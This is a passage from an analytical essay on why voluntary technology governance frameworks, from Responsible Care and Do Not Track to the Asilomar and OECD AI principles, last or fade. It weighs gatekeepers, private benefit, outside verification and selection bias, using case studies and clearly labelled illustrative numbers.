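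Governments have also written voluntary norms for their own conduct online. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 of them at the UN. They include not damaging another country's critical infrastructure or attacking its computer emergency teams. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by these norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and again in July 2025, despite further attacks in between. Governments can use the agreed wording to accuse one another, and the norms may have discouraged some attacks that nobody knows about. But a state that shuts down a foreign power grid keeps its own connections, and no gatekeeper can deny it anything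 it needs.

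## Why most voluntary frameworks fade

The privacy principles, the recombinant DNA guidelines and the internet's core standards survived, but anyone who studied only cases like these would badly overestimate how long voluntary frameworks last. Most have had no funder, trading partner or browser maker backing them. They depended on the signatories' own reasons for keeping their word, and those reasons often weakened or were never strong.

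### Many launches, few means of enforcement

The largest published count of soft law on AI comes from Arizona State University, where Gutierrez and Marchant's team found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019. The team ran a scoping review, a broad search meant to map a whole field, and labelled each programme with up to 107 variables and themes. According to Brookings, about 90 per cent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, and public bodies had created 36 per cent. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that they came from about 65 jurisdictions. The team searched mainly for texts in English, so the true total was probably higher.

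Only about 30 per cent of the programmes, roughly 190, had a publicly stated means of enforcement or implementation, and an internal committee or a set of indicators was enough to count. For the other 440 or so, none was stated publicly. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor (2021) that organisations will "certainly" abandon a programme if enforcing it is not in their interest. The published findings don't test that prediction, because they cover how programmes began, not how many are still in use.

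A study of voluntary UN-registered partnerships comes closer to measuring survival. The UN registered more than 300 of these partnerships between governments, companies and charities after its 2002 summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg. Pattberg and Widerberg reported in 2016 that 38 per cent of those sampled were inactive or had no measurable output. Another 26 per cent were active, but in ways not directly related to their stated goals. These were projects with partners and often budgets, so they are an imperfect guide to what happens to a set of principles.

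The evidence that most technology codes fade comes from case histories and partial counts like these, not from a full count. Marchant's centre commissioned case histories on biology, nanotechnology and information technology, and he described the results to the Carnegie Council as "a really mixed record".

### Free riding

Free riding means enjoying the shared benefit of a scheme, such as public trust, without bearing the cost of complying. Suppose that an industry of 50 equal firms adopts a safety code to win back the public. A firm that considers only its own profits will comply if

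*c* < *b* + *p* × *F*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *b* is the firm's private gain from doing so, *p* is the chance that somebody detects a breach and *F* is the penalty. This table uses invented numbers:

| Item | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of complying (*c*) | £1,000,000 |
| The firm's one-fiftieth share of a £3 million rise in the industry's profits (part of *b*) | £60,000 |
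| Savings from fewer accidents at its own plants (the rest of *b*) | £200,000 |
| Expected penalty avoided: a 10 per cent chance of losing £2 million (*p* × *F*) | £200,000 |

Complying would cost the firm £1 million and bring in only £460,000, so it doesn't comply. Its compliance would be worth £3 million to the industry, but nearly all of that would go to its competitors. If all 50 firms complied, each would earn £2.2 million a year more than before the code existed. But any one of them could then stop complying, save £1 million and lose only £460,000.

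A heavier penalty would solve the problem, but American competition law limits how far rival firms may punish one another, and a member of a voluntary association can escape its penalties by resigning. If the fine stayed at £2 million, the industry would have to detect nearly four in ten breaches instead of one in ten.

Larger companies also have more reason to comply. A company with 40 per cent of the industry's business would keep £1.2 million of the £3 million, so if it faced the same cost it would comply without any threat. This is why a few large firms often start such schemes and keep them going.

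Some sociologists think this calculation leaves out reasons companies might comply without a formal penalty. Executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, staff may come to believe in a code they work under, and meetings spread methods that save money as well as reduce harm. The chemical industry tested this idea on a large scale.

### Responsible Care and its members

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

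The programme had ten principles and six codes, which listed over 100 management practices. It prescribed activities but let each company set its own targets. For example, a member had to keep working to reduce waste, but it could satisfy the requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

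A voluntary scheme is open to adverse selection, meaning it can attract the members with the most to hide. A badly run plant gains more from a respectable label than a well-run one, because regulators and campaigners are more likely to target it. If outsiders can't see which members are keeping their commitments, the label protects all of them equally.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, looked for this effect in 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They used the emissions data for 1987 to 1996 that American factories must report to a federal register, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated the expected emissions of a plant of a given size. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate, then averaged the scores for each firm.

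Members were larger and better known than other firms, as the free-riding example would suggest. They were also dirtier for their size and line of business. That fits adverse selection, but the programme seems to have started with dirtier members rather than attracted them. The association was more than a century old and all its members had to take part, so most of the first participants had presumably joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. Firms that joined after 1990 looked much like existing members, and King and Lenox found no sign of dirty firms rushing to join or clean ones leaving.

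Members also did not improve faster than other firms. In one statistical model, they improved more slowly. In a second, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, though that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

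Firms that join a scheme may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addressed this by looking at each firm's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, although nothing has changed at its plant in Louisiana. Any later difference in Louisiana is then more likely to be due to membership. The working paper, on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in several calculations. The version published in 2013 covered more plants and estimated that membership raised pollution by about 16 per cent. Because the estimates differ, the exact figure may not be reliable, but neither version found the reduction promised in the code.

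The results for accidents differed from those for pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. The difference makes sense if a company bears more of the harm from an explosion than from steady emissions, which would make *b* larger in the example. An explosion can wreck the company's own plant and put its name in the news.

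The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its own regulatory institution. If the programme did protect the industry's reputation, members got the benefit they had wanted without cutting their emissions faster than their competitors.

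### What outside auditors changed

Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association tightened the programme in stages. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began reporting the names of laggards to a board committee. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the association decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by independent auditors.

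The effect of certification is difficult to detect, even though it should have made free riding harder. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced, and detected no average effect on emissions across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect.

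One likely reason is that the auditors examined management systems, not results. Nash gives the example of the optional reviews that came before certification, in which reviewers would confirm that a company had a plan for chemical spills in transit, but not whether the plan worked. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites more favourable research by King and others, in which participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. That finding concerns participants in general, so it doesn't isolate the auditors' effect.

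Responsible Care is still running in 2026, so it counts as long-lived by the weakest definition. It survived free riding and adverse selection, but the evidence that it reduced pollution is poor.

### When nobody is pressing

Nash counted only about seven codes of environmental management among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Associations wrote codes when customers demanded them or the public distrusted the industry. The drug industry had none because the public thought well of it, even though its products are also chemicals and their side effects kill many people. Nash concludes that the codes served mainly to deflect regulation.

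A scheme with that purpose becomes less valuable to its members when regulation becomes less likely. Suppose most of the £3 million in the example came from avoiding a new statute, and the figure falls to £1 million because legislators lose interest. Even the company with 40 per cent of the business would then gain only £800,000 by spending £1 million, so it would stop complying too.

In nanotechnology, the threat of regulation was weak from the start. Manufacturers were already selling engineered particles a few billionths of a metre across, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and regulators did not know who was making what. Marchant told the Carnegie Council about a private meeting about 15 years earlier at which every federal agency present expected to rely mainly on soft law for the next decade. The agencies still lacked the definitions and measurement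 methods that a regulation would need.

Britain's environment department asked companies to report voluntarily on nanoscale materials from September 2006 to September 2008, and received 13 submissions, two of them from universities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a similar programme in January 2008. By that December, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join a more demanding part of the programme that involved developing new test data. The EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the different nanoscale materials likely to be on the market had not been reported. It closed the programme at the end of 2009.

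Firms had little reason to take part. Reporting took staff time and might draw a regulator's attention to a product, while the public would never know which firms hadn't reported. France made annual reporting compulsory from 2013 and received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The French rule covered distributors as well as manufacturers and used a broad definition, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large for those factors alone to explain.

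In American online advertising, the threat of legislation was serious at first and then receded. In 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners wanted a law to control how advertising networks built profiles of web users. About a dozen networks had formed the Network Advertising Initiative, which promised to give people notice and a way to opt out. In October 2001 a new FTC chairman declined to ask Congress for privacy legislation. The initiative's membership shrank to as few as two companies, then recovered after the FTC returned to the subject in 2007.

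The collapse of internet companies in 2000 and 2001 also removed several members, so the loss of political pressure can't explain the whole decline. The recovery is easier to attribute to renewed pressure, although the industry was also growing. In a 2011 history for the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, Gellman and Pam Dixon described several other privacy schemes that companies started under threat of regulation and later neglected. They set out to document failures, so their history can't show how often such schemes succeed.

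Some schemes do outlive the threat that produced them. The video game industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board in the 1990s to keep Congress from making labels compulsory. The ratings are still used, partly because the makers of the main consoles require them and many large shops won't stock unrated games.

### Two nearly identical browser signals

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are browser settings that attach a short message to each request for a web page. Like robots.txt, neither can physically stop the recipient from ignoring the message.

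| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | DNT: 1 | Sec-GPC: 1 |
| Introduced | 2011, in Firefox | 2020 |
| Request | Do not track me, with no agreed definition of tracking | Do not sell or share my personal data |
| Duty under California law | Sites must disclose how they respond | Businesses that the state's privacy law covers must obey |

Do Not Track began with strong support. The FTC backed the idea, all the main browsers adopted the setting, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many web standards, formed a group to define it. In February 2012, when the White House published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, the main coalition of American advertisers promised to honour the signal within the year.

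The agreement soon broke down. Privacy advocates thought the signal should limit data collection, while advertisers wanted it to stop only certain uses, such as targeted advertisements. Then Microsoft announced that its next browser would turn the setting on by default. Advertisers objected that a default did not express anybody's choice, and their coalition told members they could ignore it. The coalition left the W3C group in 2013. The draft privacy bill that might have worried advertisers did not appear until 2015, and Congress never took it up. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

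California passed a law on Do Not Track in 2013, but it only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it did not respond, and many did.

A group of researchers, publishers, browser makers and advocacy organisations launched the Global Privacy Control signal in October 2020. By then, California had a privacy statute that let people opt out of the sale of their data, and the state's regulations required businesses to accept such a signal as a valid opt-out. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's claims, including that it had failed to act on the signal. In 2025 the farm-supplies chain Tractor Supply agreed to a $1.35 million fine over several violations, including one concerning opt-out signals. Several other states now have similar requirements,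 and from January 2027 California will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

Many sites still don't comply fully. Hausladen, Zimmeck and colleagues examined thousands of sites three times between December 2023 and April 2024. Each time, only 43 to 45 per cent of the sites that recorded a visitor's privacy choice in standard codes registered an opt-out in all of those codes. That is much better than the response to Do Not Track, but it shows that non-compliance can remain common under a binding rule when fines are rare.

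Companies can read and act on Global Privacy Control, which sends almost the same message as Do Not Track. This is good evidence that Do Not Track did not fail for technical reasons, but weaker evidence that the law alone made the difference. Global Privacy Control asks for something narrower and better defined, and its designers had seen what went wrong with Do Not Track. It may also cost advertisers less, because Chrome, the most popular browser, had no built-in setting for it when the first companies were fined. A better test would compare how the same company treats the signal from a visitor in California and from one in a state without such a law.

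The comparison also can't show that people end up with more privacy, because a company that stops selling a visitor's data may still collect it for its own use.

### Frameworks that had done their work

A voluntary framework can fade without having failed. The biologists' 1974 moratorium ended within a year because guidelines replaced it, and Canada's voluntary privacy code lost its separate importance when Parliament put it into a statute. Counting every abandoned framework as a failure would wrongly include both.

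Some voluntary programmes stop signing up companies because they were planned to end on a set date. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to join its 33/50 Program and cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third in 1992 and by half in 1995. Around 1,300 companies joined. Total releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year early, and the programme closed on schedule. Economists still disagree about how much it contributed, since emissions had begun to fall before it started and other rules were phasing out some of the same chemicals.

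Law also gradually came to cover much of Responsible Care. Federal rules from 1992 and 1996 on preventing chemical accidents partly overlapped with its safety codes. Phillips estimated in 2006 that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. A company that followed the codes in 2002 was therefore mostly doing what the law required. This is one reason the association redesigned the programme, and it may help explain why certification had so little visible effect.

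Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, argues that soft law should often be compared with having no governance at all. By that standard, a code that worked for five years before a statute replaced it was worth having, perhaps even if it had left nothing behind. The argument is reasonable for codes that changed conduct while they lasted. It offers little defence of the nanotechnology schemes, although their poor results did give regulators evidence that voluntary reporting was not enough. The EPA made reporting compulsory in 2017, more than seven years after its voluntary programme closed.

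Companies can also use a new law as an excuse to drop a promise that the law does not replace. In 1997 a group of American data brokers, which sold personal details such as addresses and Social Security numbers, adopted principles on who could buy this information. The group disbanded in 2001, saying that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, had made its principles unnecessary. But the Act covered financial institutions and some of the data that came from them, not everything the brokers sold. In 2005 one former member, ChoicePoint, disclosed that it had sold records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. The FTC later said that more than 163,000 people were affected.

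## Which design features go with staying power

The data brokers abandoned their principles within four years, while certificate authorities have worked under the Baseline Requirements for fifteen. Researchers trying to explain such differences usually look at how each framework works, and seven features come up repeatedly. Each feature must be defined strictly enough that two people examining the same framework would agree on whether it is present.

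- General wording: the main provisions fit on two pages and don't depend on a particular device or technique.
- Standing body: an organisation has a continuing duty to keep, interpret and revise the text, and still meets to do so.
- Planned revision: a written rule states who may change the text and how, or sets a date for it to expire or come up for review.
- Gatekeeper: somebody outside the group that has to comply can refuse money, access or connection to those who ignore the text, and has either done so or made compliance a written condition.
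- Outside verification: somebody the complier doesn't control checks what it does, not only what it has written down.
- Route into law: a legislature, regulator or court has begun to make the content binding, for example through a bill. (Funding conditions count under gatekeepers, to avoid counting them twice.)
- Private benefit: complying pays even if some competitors stop and nobody imposes a penalty. In the free-riding example, this means that *b* alone is larger than *c*.

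### What researchers expect from them

Gutierrez and Marchant, who led the count of 634 AI programmes, put most weight on incentives. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) examines what led organisations to implement soft law in environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences. According to Gutierrez and Marchant's OECD essay, *Soft law 2.0*, organisations may comply to avoid stricter law, to get insurance, grants or publication in leading journals, or to protect a reputation that certifiers and rankings can damage. The essay recommends building incentives and means of enforcement into every programme from the start. Marchant and Gutierrez returned to the idea in a 2023 law journal article, *Soft Law 2.0*.

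Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), who edited a related collection of articles, urge organisations not to spend resources on programmes they don't intend to enforce. They take this position even though the Charles Koch Foundation, which favours light regulation, paid for the project behind the collection. In one of the articles, Tournas and Bowman propose that insurers act as gatekeepers for AI, because an insurer can require a client to follow a standard before covering its losses.

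Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, singles out credible indirect enforcement and perceived legitimacy. Legitimacy is harder to use in a test, because people may regard a text as legitimate only after everyone has accepted it.

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of treaties registered with the UN and distinguished two problems that negotiators face. In many environmental agreements, each government gains by letting the others bear the cost, so the governments need a third party to settle disputes and set punishments. When governments choose a technical standard, they may argue over which one to adopt, but once they have chosen, none gains by departing from it. If the same is true of soft law, a text needs either a gatekeeper or a private benefit for those who follow it, but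 not both.

Koremenos also expects flexibility to make agreements sturdier. Most treaties in the sample have an end date, including more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains such dates as insurance against events nobody could predict at signing. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, makes the same comparison for clauses that let a government revise or renounce its commitments. A government that can renegotiate has less reason to break an agreement when circumstances change.

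Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how norms spread among governments. Campaigners first persuade a few governments, nearly always by working through an organisation. Once about a third of all states have adopted the norm, others begin to imitate them, often without any pressure at home. Eventually people take the norm for granted. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the campaign began at Seneca Falls, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Many norms never get that far. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had explained why adoption speeds up or how to predict it, so the one-third figure describes past campaigns but can't yet be used to forecast new ones.

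Their review also reports that clear and specific norms do better than ambiguous ones. This is compatible with general wording about technology, because a text can still be specific about conduct. For example, a rule that people may see their own files applies to both punched cards and cloud servers, and anyone can tell whether a record keeper has obeyed it.

The most useful study on verification is Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which examined American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with pollution law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. A threat may therefore lead firms to sign up and then do little. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through,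 so voluntary promises seem to work worst for the firms that most need to improve.

Legislators can also use binding law to provide in advance for soft-law instruments and their enforcement. Panahi and de Bittencourt Siqueira (2024), in *Soft law, hardcore?*, point to the EU's Digital Services Act as an example.

### Ten frameworks compared

The table records only what each framework had in its first five years, because a framework that survives has more time to gain a committee or a statute. "Partly" marks a weak, late or local version of a feature.

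| Framework | Outcome | General wording | Standing body | Planned revision | Gatekeeper | Outside verification | Route into law | Private benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH recombinant DNA guidelines (1976) | Lasted | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| OECD privacy guidelines (1980) | Lasted | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Core internet protocols (1980s) | Lasted | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
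| Baseline Requirements for certificates (2011) | Lasted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (2014) | Lasted | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Responsible Care (1989) | Mixed | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | Partly |
| robots.txt (1994) | Mixed | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| British nanomaterial reporting (2006) | Faded | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
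| Do Not Track (2011) | Faded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights (2012) | Faded | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Four of the features explain little here. If "partly" counts as a yes, all five lasting frameworks had a standing body, but so did two of the three that faded. Four of the lasting frameworks and two of the faded ones had planned revision, and three of the lasting ones and two of the faded ones had a route into law. General wording was more common among the frameworks that faded.

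Both faded American privacy texts had only the beginnings of a route into law, a draft bill and a disclosure rule. This does not show that a completed route makes a text last. Passage into law is one of the things that "lasting" means, so that explanation would be circular.

Gatekeepers and private benefit better separate the frameworks that lasted from those that faded. Every lasting framework had at least one of the two, if only in part, and the faded ones had neither, as Koremenos's distinction would predict. The internet protocols needed no gatekeeper because a network that departed from them cut itself off, but the certificate rules imposed costs that certificate authorities would probably have avoided if browsers had let them.

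The effect of outside verification is harder to judge. None of the faded frameworks had it, but the OECD guidelines and the internet protocols lasted without it. The three lasting frameworks that did have it also had a gatekeeper, so the table can't separate the two effects. Responsible Care is a better test because it added audits without a realistic threat of expulsion. Neither emissions nor accidents measurably improved. Audits probably achieve little unless someone is able and willing to act on a bad result.

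The history of robots.txt is stronger evidence than any row of the table, because the file stayed much the same while the incentive to respect it weakened and compliance fell.

Even so, a pattern in so few cases can be an accident. If coin tosses had decided which features each of the five lasting and three faded frameworks had, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that some rule of the form "at least one of these features" separated the two groups perfectly. The chance is that high because seven features allow 127 such rules and the analyst picks one after seeing the outcomes. The true risk is higher, because these frameworks are not a random sample and whoever fills in the table already knows which ones lasted. Changing the OECD's "partly" under gatekeeper to "no" would break the pattern.

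### Why survivors alone can't settle it

Most writing on successful soft law begins with the successes, which creates a selection problem. Suppose that governments and companies published 200 frameworks, of which 20 lasted, and that 18 of those 20 had a standing body. That sounds like strong evidence for standing bodies, but it depends on how many of the 180 faded frameworks had one too. These invented figures show two possibilities:

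| | Standing bodies common among faded texts | Standing bodies rare among faded texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting frameworks with a standing body | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Faded frameworks with a standing body | 162 of 180 | 36 of 180 |
| Chance of lasting with a standing body | 18 of 180, or 10% | 18 of 54, or 33% |
| Chance of lasting without one | 2 of 20, or 10% | 2 of 146, or about 1% |

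A standing body makes no difference in the first case, but in the second, frameworks with one are more than twenty times as likely to last. Someone who studied only the 20 survivors would see the same evidence in both cases.

Case histories have the same limitation unless they include comparable failures. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) draws 15 lessons from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Such lessons can suggest causes, but they can't supply the missing rate. Finnemore and Sikkink offer one useful comparison with a failure. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, with similar methods, but temperance never became an international norm. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms about equality and protecting vulnerable people from harm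 spread more easily, so a norm's content may matter as well as the design of the text.

Nobody has compared large numbers of lasting and faded technology frameworks, but researchers have made that comparison for international organisations. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) followed a sample of 150 founded since 1815. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors and nine had merged into other organisations. Debre and Dijkstra recorded whether each founding treaty allowed flexibility through a withdrawal clause, a loosely worded mandate, a procedure for amendment or expiry, or majority voting. None of these features had a detectable effect on survival. Only the size of the secretariat was significantly related to death, and organisations with more than 50 staff were less likely to die.

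The result on flexibility counts against planned revision and general wording, at least for organisations. The result on staff supports standing bodies less than it appears to, because every organisation in the sample had a secretariat by definition, so the study only compares large bodies with small ones. Exact staff numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra counted these organisations as small if other sources gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so obscure ones that died would tend to be counted as small. The study also doesn't rule out that governments give large staffs to the organisations they already mean to keep. Nor does size guarantee survival. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) describes major organisations that died despite strong institutions.

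Principles can also outlast the body that wrote them, as the HEW privacy committee's did. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets carried on elsewhere in 21 cases.

### Timing, sponsors, rivals and luck

The circumstances of a text's launch can affect how soon it becomes law, perhaps more than its design does. Watergate helped the HEW principles become law within about a year and a half. Britain's Younger Committee published similar safeguards in 1972 without such a scandal, and Britain did not pass a statute until 1984. Timing explains less about the eventual result, since both countries legislated and both laws drew on much the same ideas.

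A powerful sponsor is a poor predictor of whether a principle will last. A president backed the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, and the FTC and all the main browsers backed Do Not Track, but both faded, while robots.txt, which lasted, began with one man whose site was overloaded. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel land mines, which more than 120 governments signed even though the United States refused to join. They argue that a norm most needs the support of states whose refusal would defeat its purpose, such as countries that make the mines.

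Research on international organisations has found a similar pattern. The working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that the departure of the leading regional power is associated with survival. Many of those powers later return, often after reforms. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* also links survival to a large and varied membership. A sponsor's power seems to help most when the sponsor controls something that those complying need every day. Browser makers have that kind of control, whereas a president who favours a privacy bill still needs Congress to pass it.

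The absence of a competing text explains even less. Do Not Track failed without a serious rival, while the privacy principles lasted alongside several similar texts whose drafters borrowed from one another. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from the number of organisations working in the same field. Rivals may also appear because an existing organisation is already declining, since Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that governments often prefer founding a new organisation to reforming an old one.

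Luck is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that such organizations end, but Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members or from falling national income. The two studies use different samples and methods, so the disagreement is unresolved. NIH was certainly lucky that recombinant DNA proved much safer than people had feared. One serious accident in 1977 might have led Congress to replace the guidelines with a statute. Chance can also produce many survivors. If each of the 634 AI programmes had a 3 per cent chance of lasting whatever its design, about 19 would last, and anyone who studied only those could find features they shared.

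### Do texts last because they are vague?

Negotiators often choose broad language to get more signatures. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) describes this approach in framework conventions, treaties that set general aims and leave detailed commitments for later agreements. These treaties attract many members, but the commitments can stay shallow if influential members resist anything stronger. Johnson and Bowman consider the 2003 tobacco convention a success and the climate convention a mixed one.

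The OECD's compatibility test for new uses of personal data supports the idea that vague principles last longer. The test lets record keepers judge which uses are compatible, so governments with very different laws could accept it, and the OECD's members saw no reason to change it in 2013 or 2021. Fewer governments would probably have accepted a stricter rule, such as HEW's requirement of consent.

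The certificate rules have lasted even though they leave little to interpret and have become stricter over time. Certificate authorities tolerate them because browsers would otherwise reject their certificates.

Vagueness therefore seems to substitute for enforcement. If nobody can penalise signatories for leaving, the text has to remain acceptable to all of them, and a text that demands little is easier to accept. A gatekeeper that wants strict rules can sustain them. But vagueness alone doesn't preserve a text. The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, for example, was vague and didn't last.

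### Predictions for AI commitments

If this analysis is right, observers of AI governance should see the following:

- Companies will weaken or drop commitments that cost them more than they gain and that no gatekeeper enforces. They are most likely to do so when a competitor declines to match them or when legislation becomes less likely.
- Commitments that customers, insurers, funders or government buyers write into their own conditions will more often still affect conduct after ten years.
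- A standing committee or a review date will, by itself, do little to distinguish the commitments that last.
- Outside audits will change conduct only where somebody can withhold something valuable after a bad result, and does.

The predictions about costly commitments and gatekeepers deserve moderate confidence, because both the table and the change in robots.txt support them. The predictions about committees and review dates and about audits deserve less. The only large study behind the first concerns international organisations, and the second relies heavily on evidence from a single industry. Ten hand-picked cases can't support an estimate of how much any feature helps.

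A much better test will be possible in December 2029, when the newest of the 634 AI programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's database turn ten. Their team recorded the programmes' enforcement mechanisms before anyone knew which programmes would last, and separated internal mechanisms, such as staff training, from external ones, such as third-party verification. Researchers could then find out which programmes still affect laws, institutions or conduct, ideally without knowing how the team had classified them. Some comparisons will rest on few cases, since only 16 of the programmes were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, compared with 158 sets of principles. Organisations that arrange outside checks may be more committed to begin with, which would make the checks look more effective than they are. If programmes with external mechanisms have lasted no better than the others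 despite that advantage, the case for outside enforcement will be much weaker.

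## AI principles and pledges since 2017

The oldest well-known set of AI principles turns ten in January 2027, almost three years before most of the 634 programmes can be tested. The other principles and pledges that groups or governments have agreed on are younger, and the latest dates from September 2026. None can yet count as having lasting influence, and there are only early signs, such as a definition that legislators copied, a deadline that some companies met and a study of how much companies could show they had done.

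### Two early sets of principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, brought more than a hundred researchers, executives and academics to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. They discussed a long list of draft principles and adopted the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported as the Asilomar AI Principles. Two of these are that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thousands of people signed the principles, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind.

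The organisers chose the biologists' venue but did not set up anything like the NIH committee that wrote the recombinant DNA guidelines. Nobody was responsible for interpreting or revising the AI principles. The institute still publishes them, but it has put its later work into new texts.

The principles have mostly influenced what people say. California's legislature endorsed all 23 in a 2018 resolution, which imposed no duties. In March 2023 the institute quoted one of them in an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the leading laboratories did not pause. Musk signed both the principles and the letter, and that year he founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. There is little sign that the principle on cooperation slowed the competition between laboratories, though one signatory's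 conduct can't show that it had no effect on anyone.

In May 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, which are also non-binding and about as general as the Asilomar text. Five principles apply to everyone who develops or runs AI systems, and cover benefit to people and the planet, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Five recommendations are addressed to governments, and include investing in research and preparing workers. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text.

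A committee of governments had to report on the OECD's AI principles within five years. The OECD revised them in May 2024, after chatbots and image generators had come into wide use. The new version refers to misinformation and adds that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause harm. By the time of the revision, 47 governments had signed up, counting the EU as one.

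The OECD's clearest influence on law so far is its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI with a list of programming techniques. Legislators dropped the list, and the final Act of 2024 uses almost the same wording as the definition OECD members revised in November 2023. According to a recital in the Act, its definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. EU negotiators were still settling their text when the OECD revised its own, so each may have influenced the other. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also uses nearly the same wording as the OECD, and California adopted a shorter version that year. The US Congress had already put the OECD's 2019 wording into a law on AI research.

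The OECD's influence on the duties in these laws is much harder to trace. Pasqua credits the Act's transparency and accountability requirements to the EU expert group's guidelines, which came out a month before the OECD's principles. The two texts overlap so much that a legislator could have taken the same idea from either.

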